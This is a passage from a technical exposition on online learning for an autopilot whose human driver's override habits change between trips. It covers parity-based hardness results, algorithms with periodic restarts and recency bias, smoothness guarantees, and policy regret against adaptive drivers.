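Radanovic and colleagues describe such a driver with two numbers. The policy change, ρ, is the largest change in the driver's action probabilities in any state from one trip to the next, measured by summing the absolute differences across actions. If a driver takes over in the fast lane with probability 0.2 on one trip and 0.5 on the next, the probability of not taking over falls by 0.3 as well, so the change in that state is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The maximum is 2. The driver's influence, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much a change in the driver's policy can alter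 the probabilities of the next state. At 1, those probabilities can change by as much as the policy did.

The hardness theorem concerns a driver whose influence is 1 and whose policy change doesn't shrink as the number of trips, T, grows. Suppose an autopilot runs in time polynomial in T and the number of states, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the number of states times T^β, with β below 1. Its average regret per trip then tends to zero as T grows. The theorem shows that any such autopilot would yield an equally good polynomial-time algorithm for online agnostic parity learning, a problem that most researchers believe has no such algorithm.

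### Parity with wrong labels

A lamp has three switches, some of which do nothing. The lamp is off when all the switches are down, and flipping any working switch turns it on or off. So it is on exactly when an odd number of working switches are up. Parity learning is the task of finding the working switches from a record of switch positions and lamp states.

The value 1 means "up" or "on", and 0 means "down" or "off". The variables s1, s2 and s3 are each 1 if the corresponding switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

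| Switch positions | Lamp | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s1 + s2 is odd |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s2 + s3 is odd |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s1 + s2 + s3 is even |

The first and last lines together give s3 = 1. The middle line then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so switches 1 and 3 work. The same elimination handles n switches in polynomial time.

Now suppose the record wrongly lists the last lamp state as 1. The same steps give s3 = 0, s2 = 1 and s1 = 0. One wrong label reverses all three answers, and nothing in the record reveals the mistake. More observations would eventually contradict each other without showing which is wrong. Elimination also adds equations together, which compounds the errors. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 20 equations is right only about 50.6% of the time.

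With three switches, we can test all eight possible sets against the record. Any two sets disagree about the lamp in exactly four of the eight switch positions. If the record covers every position and contains one error, the true set has one mismatch and every other set has three or five. With 100 switches, there are 2^100 sets to test. We also can't find the true set by improving a guess one switch at a time, because a set that is wrong about a single switch still mispredicts the lamp in half of all positions, which is no better than guessing at random.

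The fastest known method is from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003). It searches a huge record for small groups of observations whose sums cancel most of the switches, so fewer errors accumulate. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) compares it with two methods that need less data but more time.

| Method, for a constant error rate | Observations needed | Running time |
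|---|---|---|
| Testing every set | about n | about 2^n |
| An intermediate method | n^(1+ε), for a small ε | 2^O(n / log log n) |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | 2^O(n / log n) | 2^O(n / log n) |

Ignoring the constant in the exponent, the last method takes around 2^100 steps for 1,000 switches, which is far fewer than 2^1000 but still too many to be practical. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) also lists this method as the fastest known, and describes beating it, or proving that nobody can, as an open problem. People believe the problem is hard mostly because of this long lack of progress, and designers of cryptographic schemes have relied on that belief.

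The theorem's version of the problem is "online" because the learner must predict each lamp state before seeing it. It is "agnostic" because the labels may be wrong for any reason, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best-fitting set. Random errors are a special case, so the agnostic version is at least as hard as the version with random errors.

### Hiding the switches in a two-lane road

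In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues recast parity learning as an adversarial shortest-path problem in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*. A learner crosses a layered network once per round, and an opponent changes the links and their weights between rounds. The network that encodes a parity has two nodes in each layer, so it looks like a two-lane road.

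Each stretch of the road stands for one switch. The car can change lanes on that stretch if the switch is up, and must keep its lane if the switch is down. The car starts in the left lane. There is a penalty of 1 for finishing in the left lane when the lamp is on, or in the right lane when it is off.

Any set of switches now corresponds to a policy. For switches 1 and 3, the policy is to change lanes on stretches 1 and 3 whenever possible and to keep the lane everywhere else. The car finishes in the right lane exactly when it has changed lanes an odd number of times, which happens exactly when an odd number of working switches are up. The three correct observations from before look like this:

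| Lane changes possible on | The policy changes lanes on | Final lane | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| stretches 1 and 2 | 1 | right | on |
| stretches 2 and 3 | 3 | right | on |
| all three stretches | 1 and 3 | left | off |

This policy costs nothing when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong.

An efficient learner for the road could therefore also predict the lamp. Given new switch positions, the prediction is "on" if the learner's current policy would take the car to a finish in the right lane. The true lamp state then sets that round's losses, so the learner's loss is 1 exactly when the prediction was wrong. Its regret is measured against every policy for the road, including the policy for each set of switches. Other policies, such as changing lanes only from left to right, can only make this standard stricter. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the policy for the true set is wrong on about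 10% of rounds, while guessing is wrong on 50%. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds would have to bring its error rate down to about 10%.

A 2004 paper claimed to prove that the general problem, learning when transitions change arbitrarily, is computationally hard. The first version of Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) pointed out apparent gaps in that proof and called the existence of an efficient algorithm an open question. By the time of the conference version, the 2004 claim had been withdrawn and the parity argument had replaced it.

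### Giving the opponent's powers to the driver

Radanovic and colleagues complete the chain by letting the driver do what the opponent does. Their MDP has one state for each node, so two per layer plus a start and an end. The autopilot has two actions, one for each node of the next layer. The driver has nine:

- One action keeps the car where it is and earns nothing.
- Four actions send the car to a particular node whatever the autopilot does. There is one for each combination of the two nodes and a reward of 0 or 1.
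- Four actions let the autopilot choose the node. They differ in whether neither choice, the first, the second or both earn a reward of 1.

By picking the right action in each state, the driver can reproduce any arrangement of links and rewards. To limit the policy change, the driver keeps the car where it is with probability 1 − ρ in every state before the end. With probability ρ, the driver takes the action that encodes the current trip's network, and only this part varies between trips. (By the measure defined above, moving a probability of ρ from one action to another counts as 2ρ, but a factor of 2 makes no difference to the argument.)

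The car now spends 1/ρ steps in each state on average, so a crossing takes about 1/ρ times as long, and the average reward per step and the regret are both multiplied by a factor of order ρ. An autopilot with low regret in the car therefore also has low regret on the original network, where its regret is larger by a factor of order 1/ρ.

This holds for any constant ρ, however small. With ρ = 0.01, the driver behaves identically 99% of the time on every trip, and dividing by ρ multiplies the regret by 100 however many trips there are. The problem is hard because the changes never die down, so "abrupt" is a slightly misleading word for the difficulty. A small ρ does limit the loss, because the average reward per step in this construction is at most of order ρ, and even a bad autopilot can't lose more than that. The theorem rules out an efficient way to bring the loss per trip to zero, but it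 doesn't establish how large the remaining loss has to be. If ρ itself shrinks as the trips go on, dividing by it inflates the regret more and more and the argument breaks down, so efficient algorithms may exist for drivers who change slowly.

No real driver has those nine actions, but the parity road also works with ordinary overrides. The driver overrides the autopilot to keep the car in its lane on stretches whose switch is down, and does nothing on stretches whose switch is up. At the end of the road, the driver overrides once more if the car is in the lane that the label penalises. The overrides along the way incur the same penalty under every autopilot policy, so they cancel out of the regret, leaving one override penalty for each wrong prediction. The problem is therefore hard even if the driver only permits or refuses lane changes, in a different pattern on each trip.

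### Enough data, too much computation

The autopilot in this problem doesn't lack information. It could keep a weight for every possible policy and choose one at random in proportion to the weights. After the trip, it would work out what each policy would have earned with the driver's revealed habits, then cut the weights of the policies that did badly. For losses between 0 and 1 per trip and N policies, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári quote a bound on the regret of one such method:

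4√(T · log N) + log N.

A road with 100 states and two autopilot actions has 2^100 policies that pick a definite action in each state, and the natural logarithm of 2^100 is only about 69. After a million trips the bound is about 33,000, or 0.033 per trip. Doubling the number of states only doubles the number of trips needed to reach the same loss per trip. But the autopilot has to update 2^100 weights, about 10^30, after every trip. A computer that updated a billion billion weights per second would need about 40,000 years per trip.

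The best fixed policy may also need to randomise if the car can return to a state it has left. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cover this case by weighting a fine grid of randomised policies. The regret still grows roughly as the square root of T, provided the effect of the starting state fades quickly, but the method requires even more weights.

The same method is more practical when the autopilot competes only with a short list of driving styles. With 1,000 styles, the regret bound is about 0.11 per trip after 10,000 trips, and the update is quick if the autopilot can compute how each style would have done. But the autopilot has low regret only against the best style on the list, which may be much worse than the best policy for the road.

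All of this assumes that the autopilot sees the driver's whole policy after each trip. Radanovic and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that trips are long enough to reveal the policy. An autopilot that saw only the driver's actions could also run short of data. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) cites earlier results showing that achieving low regret against an arbitrary opponent takes infeasible amounts of both data and computation.

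### Hardness without the parity assumption

Nobody has shown that learning parity with noise is NP-hard, so someone could find a fast algorithm for it without settling whether P equals NP. The theorem would then imply nothing about the autopilot.

Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, replaces this assumption with a more standard one. He proves that when both rewards and transitions change arbitrarily, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret of order T^(1−δ), for any constant δ > 0, unless NP ⊆ BPP. This condition means that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few complexity theorists expect it to hold.

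Brown's proof starts from 3SAT, like the earlier one for commitment without memory. Each trip takes one clause and visits up to three junctions, one for each variable in the clause. At a junction, the autopilot chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the clause, the trip earns 1 and nothing further happens. Otherwise, the car goes on to the next junction. Many clauses share the same junctions, so a policy amounts to one assignment of values to all the variables. But a policy might act differently at a junction depending on whether the car reaches it first, second or third, so Brown includes each clause with its variables in all six possible orders.

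Tossing a coin at each junction satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. In that case, a learner with low regret would satisfy nearly all of them. So under Brown's assumption, an efficient learner can't guarantee a loss noticeably below 1/8 per trip, a figure the parity theorem did not provide.

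Brown's trips also take only three steps, or four if the opponent can't choose where the trip starts, while the parity road needs about as many steps as it has layers. Limiting the length of trips therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. Brown's opponent changes the transitions directly rather than through a driver, but a driver who could pick the next junction would have the same power.

### What kind of driver is hard to learn

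In the parity construction, the driver's habits for every trip can be fixed before the first trip begins. With the best-responding driver, the hardness came from the driver's response to the autopilot, but here changes in the driver's habits are enough to cause it. Since this driver would have behaved the same way whatever the autopilot did, regret and policy regret are equal, so the hardness doesn't result from choosing the wrong measure.

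The driver needn't be malicious. Parity learning seems to be hard even when the switch positions are random, so the driver can toss a coin on each stretch to decide whether to permit lane changes. The difficulty comes from a hidden rule that connects those coin tosses to the final override. If there were no such rule and the final override were random too, every policy would do about equally well, and the autopilot's regret would be close to zero. It seems unlikely that real drivers follow hidden parity rules, so the theorem is better read as a limit on guarantees meant to cover every possible driver than as a prediction about any particular one.

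Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also identify which related problems are easy. They describe the problems as networks whose links represent the moves that the driver leaves open.

| Available moves | Rewards | Efficient learning with low regret |
|---|---|---|
| random | arbitrary | possible |
| arbitrary | random, from a fixed distribution | possible |
| arbitrary, but from a few patterns | arbitrary | possible, with regret proportional to the number of patterns |
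| arbitrary | arbitrary | as hard as noisy parity |

The case with a few patterns is the most relevant to driving. A driver who switches without warning between five sets of habits, say rested, tired, hurried, distracted and nervous, changes as abruptly as the parity driver, but the regret grows only as five times the square root of the number of trips, T, leaving aside factors that depend on the road. The parity driver is hard because nearly every trip brings a new pattern. The guarantee becomes useless once the number of patterns grows as fast as the square root of T, while the hardness proof needs it to grow in proportion to T. The 2013 paper left open what happens between these two rates.

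A driver's habits can also contain a hidden parity without changing between trips, if the driver has a memory. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) adapts the parity network to a two-player game and concludes that learning the best response to a policy with memory is computationally hard, under the same assumption about noisy parity. In the driving version, the driver would toss new coins on every trip, remember them, and let them determine the final override. The rule stays the same, but it depends on the earlier tosses as well as the current state. The usual remedy is to add the driver's recent history to the state, but that would mean recording every coin toss, which doubles the number of states with each stretch.

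The problem doesn't, in general, get easier if the driver is a sensible learner too. Foster and colleagues show this for games in which each player has a separate reward and runs a learning algorithm. No polynomial-time method can give every player low regret, even if its designer knows the game exactly. The result holds for two players whose policies depend only on the current state, and for three players with any policies. It assumes that there is no fast way to solve the problems in a class called PPAD, which includes finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

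The result doesn't apply to a driver who shares both the autopilot's reward and its beliefs about the road. In that case, dynamic programming finds the jointly best pair of policies, and neither party has any regret if both follow them on every trip. The result may still matter for a driver who misjudges the road, because the driver's mistaken beliefs can act like a separate reward.

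## A driver whose habits change slowly

The parity argument breaks down if the driver's policy change per trip, ρ, shrinks as the number of trips, T, grows. Radanovic and colleagues show that efficient learning then becomes possible. They assume that ρ is at most of order T^(−α) for some α above 0, and give two polynomial-time algorithms with a regret of at most order

T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4).

The exponent is below 1 for every positive α, so the loss per trip tends to zero. This holds no matter why the driver changes, even if the driver is reacting to the autopilot, a case that most earlier work on changing MDPs did not allow.

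### How much change the assumption allows

The figures below are for 10,000 trips and ignore constant factors.

| α | Largest change per trip | Largest total change | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,390 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 193 |
| 7/4 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 10 |

A complete change of habits, such as going from never taking over in some state to always taking over there, measures 2. At α = 1/2 the driver can change completely 50 times if each change takes at least 200 trips. At α = 1 the driver can get halfway through one such change, and at α = 7/4 the driver is effectively fixed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and regret is the sum of each trip's loss in average reward per step, so it can't exceed 10,000. A regret of 1,390 is a loss of about 0.14 per trip.

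A driver's α depends on the number of trips. Someone who changes by 0.01 per trip has α = 1/2 over 10,000 trips and α = 1/3 over a million. The bound on the loss per trip is ρ^(3/7), or about 0.14, in both cases. As the hardness theorem would suggest, more trips don't help if the driver keeps changing at the same speed.

The bound is also poor for a driver who changes quickly for a week while getting used to a new autopilot feature and then settles, because ρ depends on the largest single change. If the largest early change is 0.3, the bound is about 0.6 per trip for all 10,000 trips, even if the driver's habits don't change during the last 9,900.

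### One learner per state

Both algorithms extend a method that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour developed for MDPs where the rewards change but the transitions don't. Each state has its own small learner, which chooses the autopilot's action probabilities in that state. After every trip, the learner needs a score for each action. The immediate reward would be a poor score because an action can give a high reward now but leave the car badly placed for what comes next.

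The algorithms use Q-values instead. An action's Q-value is the total amount by which future rewards exceed the current policy's long-run average if the autopilot takes that action now and follows its current policy afterwards. Suppose the current policy averages a reward of 0.6 per step, and moving to the fast lane would yield 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.6 on every later step. The Q-value of moving is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The autopilot can compute these values after the trip because it knows the road and has seen the driver's policy.

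The learner then chooses the probabilities w(a) that maximise

Σ_a w(a) · [sum of a's past Q-values + a's latest Q-value] − R(w)/ε.

R(w) is a penalty for concentrating on a few actions, and a larger learning rate ε weakens it. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which must be a mistake, since it would reward concentration. With a common entropy-based R, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to ε times its score in the square brackets. If ε is 0.5 and one of two actions scores 2 higher than the other, the autopilot picks it about 73% of the time. The latest Q-value counts twice because it serves as a forecast of the next one, which is good if the driver changes slowly.

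Separate learners can produce a good overall policy because of an identity. On any trip, the loss relative to a comparison policy is

Σ_s d(s) · g(s),

where g(s) is how far the learner in state s fell short of the comparison policy, measured in Q-values, and d(s) is how often the comparison policy would have visited s with that trip's driver. If d(s) never changed, low regret in every state would add up to low regret overall.

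But the driver's habits affect where the car goes, so d(s) drifts as those habits change. Suppose the learner at one junction does 0.2 worse than the comparison policy on half of the trips and 0.2 better on the other half, so its own regret is zero. If the comparison policy would spend 20% of its time at that junction on the bad trips and none on the good ones, the junction still adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the loss on each bad trip, or 0.02 per trip on average.

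### Forgetting old trips

Over a few trips with a slowly changing driver, d(s) hardly changes. The simpler algorithm, experts with periodic restarts, therefore erases every learner's memory after each block of Γ trips. The drawback in a car is that the learners then have no scores, so with the entropy penalty the autopilot spends one trip choosing every available manoeuvre with equal probability. Radanovic and colleagues worry that a person might respond badly to such sudden changes.

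The other algorithm, experts with double recency bias, avoids restarts. Before each trip, it computes Γ policies and uses their average. The first policy is based on the last trip, the second on the last two trips, and so on up to the last Γ trips. If Γ = 3, the latest trip influences all three policies, the trip before it influences two, and the one before that influences one.

The average changes gradually because today's policy based on five trips uses the same data as yesterday's policy based on four, plus one more trip. Only yesterday's longest window has no counterpart today, which adds at most 2/Γ to the change. The autopilot's policy change from one trip to the next is at most

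9ε / (1 − e^(−1/ω)) + 2/Γ.

Here ω is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the effect of the car's starting position has fallen to about 37% of its original size. Both algorithms set ε = Γ^(−1/4). The largest possible change is 2, and if ω = 10, the bound is below that only when Γ exceeds about 5 million trips. The actual changes may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that the autopilot behaves smoothly with windows of a practical length. The regret bound is twice the one for periodic restarts, although it grows at the same rate.

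### Choosing the window

Leaving out constants, the regret bound for both algorithms is

T · Γ^(−3/4) + I · ρ · T · Γ,

where I is the driver's influence. The first term is the cost of a short memory. A learner that starts afresh has a regret of order Γ^(1/4) over a block of Γ trips, and there are T/Γ blocks. The other term is the cost of the driver's drift. After k trips in a block, the visit frequencies may have moved by an amount of order kIρ. Adding this up over the block gives order Γ²Iρ, and multiplying by T/Γ blocks gives the term above.

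With 10,000 trips, ρ = 0.01 and I = 1, the two costs are as follows.

| Window Γ | Cost of short memory | Cost of drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trips | 2,990 | 500 | 3,490 |
| 14 trips | 1,380 | 1,400 | 2,780 |
| 50 trips | 530 | 5,000 | 5,530 |

The earlier figure of 1,390 is the size of each term when they are equal, at a window of about 14 trips. In general, the terms are equal at Γ = T^(4α/7), which gives the exponent 1 − 3α/7. At α = 1 the best window is 193 trips. At α = 7/4 it covers all T trips, so the autopilot never has to discard any data. The window can't grow beyond that, so an even slower driver doesn't improve the bound and the exponent stays at 1/4. The abstract that Radanovic and colleagues published in the conference listing omits this lower limit on the exponent, so applying it at α = 2 would wrongly give a regret of about 4, where the theorem gives 10.

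The bound is also of order T^(1/4) when the driver changes slowly but has no influence on the car's movements. In that case, the method of Even-Dar and colleagues guarantees a bound of order √T. Over 10,000 trips, √T is 100 and T^(1/4) is 10. The improvement comes from using the last trip to predict the next one.

### From low regret to good joint driving

Regret treats the driver's behaviour as fixed, and *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) calls it inadequate for judging a learner whose opponent adapts. If the driver always overrides in the fast lane of the two-lane road, an autopilot that always chooses the slow lane has no regret but earns 6, though the pair could earn 10 together.

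Radanovic and colleagues close the gap with a condition from game theory called smoothness. Let V(π, δ) be the long-run average reward when the autopilot follows π and the driver follows δ, and let (π\*, δ\*) be a jointly best pair. The MDP is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every π and δ,

V(π\*, δ) ≥ λ · V(π\*, δ\*) − μ · V(π, δ).

This limits how much damage the driver can do by departing from δ\* while the autopilot follows π\*.

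The guarantee takes two steps. If the autopilot has low regret, then on average it earns at least what π\* would have earned with the same drivers, apart from a loss that tends to zero. By smoothness, π\* would have earned at least λ times the joint optimum minus μ times what the autopilot actually earned. Moving the autopilot's earnings to one side shows that they are at least

λ/(1 + μ)

times the joint optimum. Trips of finite length add a correction that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

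On the two-lane road, the autopilot and driver do best together when the autopilot takes the fast lane and the driver never overrides it. The highest possible value of λ/(1 + μ) is 0.4, because a driver who always overrides reduces the reward from 10 to 4. The guaranteed reward is therefore 4, while always choosing the slow lane earns 6 whatever the driver does.

This weakness is general. The smoothness condition has to hold when π is π\*, where it reduces to V(π\*, δ) being at least λ/(1 + μ) times the joint optimum. So an autopilot that follows π\* on every trip and never learns has the same guarantee from the outset. This is the naive autopilot that did so badly with a driver who misjudges the road. Learning can still help, since low regret also means doing nearly as well as the slow-lane policy or any other fixed policy, but the smoothness guarantee doesn't capture that benefit.

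Radanovic and colleagues also relate smoothness to influence for rewards that depend only on the state. As the driver's influence falls to zero, λ can approach 1 with μ = 0, so the guarantee approaches the full joint optimum. But their result requires both the driver and the autopilot to have little influence. With a mixing time of 10 steps, an optimal average reward of 0.8 and no restrictions on either policy, both influences must be below about 0.02. A driver who can take the wheel and determine where the car goes has an influence close to 1.

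### What the guarantee is worth in practice

The constants left out of the regret bound grow roughly as the sixth power of the mixing time, while the bound for the older method of Even-Dar and colleagues grows only as the square. Radanovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the driver's effect on the transitions.

These constants are enormous. For a practically fixed driver (α = 7/4) and a mixing time of 10 steps, the paper's bound for double recency bias stays above T, the largest possible regret, until about 300 trillion trips. The paper notes that one of the constants is loose, and replacing it with the more exact expression behind it lowers the figure to about 4 trillion. Even with a mixing time of one step, the bound with the paper's constants takes about 77 million trips to fall below T. The algorithms might do well much sooner, but the paper reports no experiments that could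 show it.

The mixing assumption is hard to satisfy on a road. It requires the difference between any two starting situations to shrink by a fixed proportion at every step. A car one kilometre along the road and another five kilometres along can't reach the same place in one step, so the difference between them doesn't shrink at all. Requiring convergence over many steps would be more realistic, but the proofs use the one-step version.

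The autopilot also needs an exact road model and access to the driver's whole policy after each trip. Suppose the driver's probability of taking over in some state rises from 0.2 to 0.205, which counts as a policy change of 0.01. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 6,400 visits to the state within one trip, but dangerous situations may come up less than once per trip. Radanovic and colleagues leave noisy estimates to future work.

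### Limiting the total change instead

A limit on the total change suits many drivers better than a limit per trip. A driver who abandons a habit after one near miss may change by 2 between two trips, which violates any useful limit per trip, but the total is still only 2. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives this as the main advantage of a total budget, which covers both gradual and abrupt changes. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines such a budget for repeated episodes. For transitions it is

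B = Σ_m Σ_h max over s, a of ‖P_h^m(· | s, a) − P_h^(m+1)(· | s, a)‖,

where P_h^m gives the transition probabilities at step h of trip m. Only changes between trips count, so the driver can behave quite differently at the beginning and end of the same trip.

Periodic restarts can also handle a few abrupt changes, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Its proof treats each block separately, and a sudden change within one block can add no more than that block's entire reward to the regret. With blocks of 14 trips, ten sudden changes would add at most 140.

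Before 2019, researchers had tied regret to the amount of change. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues mention a 2009 bound by Yu and Mannor that scales with the variation in the transitions and can grow in proportion to time. In *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018) let both rewards and transitions change, and work out the best window length. They compare the learner with an optimal policy that changes along with the MDP, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed policy.

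Methods of this kind can do without the driver's policy. They treat the driver as part of a changing road and estimate the combined behaviour from recent experience. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) identifies a difficulty with doing this. Learners often plan optimistically, choosing the most favourable model that is consistent with recent data. When the data come from a changing MDP, the models that fit them can make some states extremely slow to reach, which weakens the guarantee. The paper's remedy is to widen the range of models that the learner considers. If the learner knows the budgets B_r for rewards and B_p for transitions, its regret is at most of order

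D · (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · N^(3/4),

up to logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of steps, and D reflects how long it can take to get from one state to another.

For the driver who changes by 0.01 per trip over 10,000 trips of 100 steps each, each budget is at most 100. The factors involving the budgets and N come to about 0.12 per step, close to the 0.14 found above. But the factor for 100 states and 5 actions multiplies this by 48, before D is included, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. This guarantee has the advantage of not requiring access to the driver's policy, but it is uninformative at the same number of trips.

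Choosing the window also requires knowing how much the driver will change. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* describes an extension for when this is unknown, in which a second learning algorithm tunes the first as it runs. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) allows the rewards to change arbitrarily and bounds the regret by about √T + C, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are. At worst, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee disappears, so the result is consistent with the hardness theorems.

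The best fixed policy is a weak standard for a driver who can change completely 50 times. Suppose the driver on the two-lane road always overrides in the fast lane during the first half of the trips and never in the second half. Always choosing the fast lane averages 7, the highest of any fixed policy, while switching from slow to fast halfway through averages 8. For partners who change strategy, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses tracking regret, which compares the learner with the best sequence of choices that switches a limited number of times. The proof for periodic restarts implicitly gives a similar guarantee. Its bound for each block holds against any comparison policy, so the total bound also holds against a sequence that uses the best policy for each block.

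Sometimes the driver's habits change slowly because of how the driver and autopilot both learn. In *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022), all players know the transitions and run the same algorithm. As a result, the sum of their squared policy changes grows only logarithmically with T, and each player's regret is of order T^(3/4). Foster and colleagues' hardness result implies that this can't be an efficient guarantee for every game, so it must depend on further conditions or on factors that become very large in some games. It also applies only if the driver runs the prescribed algorithm.

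*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the slow-change condition to opponents that remember past rounds. The players repeat a one-state game, and each can base its choices on the last M rounds. Adding those rounds to the state turns the repeated game into a Markov game, in which a learner can account for the opponent's reactions. If the autopilot and the driver each have two actions, there are 4^M possible histories, or more than a million when M is 10.

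## A driver who learns from the autopilot's behaviour

The algorithms for slowly changing drivers are designed to keep regret low, which can favour the wrong policy when the driver's habits react to the autopilot. On the two-lane road, let q be the share of trips the autopilot makes in the fast lane, and suppose the driver's probability p of overriding there equals q. Holding q at 2/3 has zero regret and earns 6, but holding it at 1/3 would earn about 6.67 once the driver had adjusted.

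The driver may take a while to adjust. Suppose p is the average of q over the last ten trips, including the current one. If an autopilot moves from q = 2/3 to q = 1/3, its expected reward is only 6.07 on the first trip and doesn't reach 6.67 until the tenth. Short trials can also make a bad policy look good. If an autopilot switches to always choosing the fast lane after a long period at q = 1/3, its expected reward is 7.6 on the first trip, because the driver still overrides only 40% of the time. If it keeps choosing the fast lane, its expected reward falls to 4.

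To write policy regret as a formula, let π_t be the autopilot's policy on trip t, and let f_t(π_1, …, π_t) be the driver's policy on that trip, which may depend on everything the autopilot has done so far. If V(π, δ) is the expected reward of a trip on which the autopilot follows π and the driver follows δ, the policy regret after T trips is

max over π of Σ_t [ V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t)) ].

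The first term is what the autopilot would have earned by using π from the first trip. Ordinary regret has f_t(π_1, …, π_t) in both terms.

### Memory and consistency

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora work out which drivers let an autopilot achieve low policy regret. Their autopilot is given the rewards but has to learn the transition probabilities, and it observes the driver's actions on each trip rather than the driver's whole policy.

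No learning method works for every driver with an unlimited memory. For any method, there is a driver and a road on which policy regret grows in proportion to T. The proof uses a driver who remembers the policy the autopilot used on the first trip. On the two-lane road, one driver might always trust the autopilot after it starts in the fast lane, but override it in the fast lane on every later trip if it starts in the slow lane. Another might override it in both lanes on every later trip if it starts in the fast lane, and never override it if it starts in the slow lane. The autopilot can't tell these drivers apart before the first trip. If it starts in the wrong lane, it gets 6 per trip instead of 10 with the first driver, and 4 instead of 6 with the second. It can't correct this with anything it learns later.

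A driver who reacts only to the autopilot's last m policies eventually forgets a bad start. But if the driver's way of reacting can change arbitrarily between trips, even a driver who ignores the autopilot altogether can force it to collect an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of a trip. The autopilot facing the parity driver lacked only computing time, but here it also lacks data.

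Even if the driver always reacts in the same way to the same recent policies, learning can still take as many trips as there are policies. Suppose a road has 30 junctions with two options at each, and the driver overrides everywhere unless the autopilot uses one particular combination of options. Each failed trip rules out only one of more than a billion combinations. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can be at least of order min(T, number of policies) for such drivers. Showing the autopilot the driver's whole policy after each trip doesn't help, because the autopilot can't infer from the reaction to one combination how the driver would react to the others.

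Their remedy is a condition they call consistency. If two autopilot policies are the same in some state at some step, the driver must behave the same way there under both. A consistent driver's wariness at a junction depends only on what the autopilot does at that junction. With S states, H steps and A autopilot actions, the autopilot has to learn only HSA reactions, whereas it might otherwise have to try A^(HS) policies. For 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, that is 200 reactions instead of about 10^30 policies.

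If the consistent driver reacts only to the current policy, the policy regret is at most of order

H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT),

up to logarithmic factors, where B is the number of driver actions. The loss per trip therefore tends to zero, though slowly. With B = 3 and the small road above, the bound takes about 13 million trips to fall to a tenth of the highest possible reward, leaving out constants and logarithms.

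For drivers with a longer memory, a second algorithm changes policy rarely. It uses each trial policy for m − 1 trips before it starts collecting data, so that the driver's memory contains only that policy. This avoids mistakes like the 7.6 on the two-lane road. The regret still grows as √T, but the bound gets worse if some situations on the road are very unlikely.

Consistency also makes planning easy once the driver's reactions are known. The backward pass works again because the autopilot's choices late in the trip no longer affect the driver's behaviour early on. Nguyen-Tang and Arora acknowledge that their learning algorithms are computationally inefficient, since they search the whole set of policies. It looks as though a backward pass could replace that search for a driver who reacts only to the current policy.

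The condition excludes any driver who looks ahead. In the earlier shortcut example, the driver switched the autopilot off at the start because of what it would do near the end. Two policies that differ only at the shortcut therefore get different reactions at the start, which violates consistency. The best-responding driver of Dimitrakakis and colleagues is a counterexample to the view of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, who defend the condition as natural for self-interested opponents and suggest that playing optimally requires it. The theory still holds under small departures from consistency, but they add a loss on every trip that doesn't shrink with more data.

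### Planning against a driver who keeps score

Planning can be hard even when we know exactly how the driver learns. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies an opponent who uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm with low regret. Such a driver adds up what each possible response would have earned on all the trips so far, then picks each response with probability proportional to e raised to η times its total, where η is the learning rate.

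Suppose the driver values the fast lane at 3, the slow lane at 6 and an override at 4, and decides whether to override before knowing the lane. Each trip in the fast lane adds 1 to D, the cumulative advantage of overriding over sitting still, and each trip in the slow lane subtracts 2. The driver overrides with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηD)).

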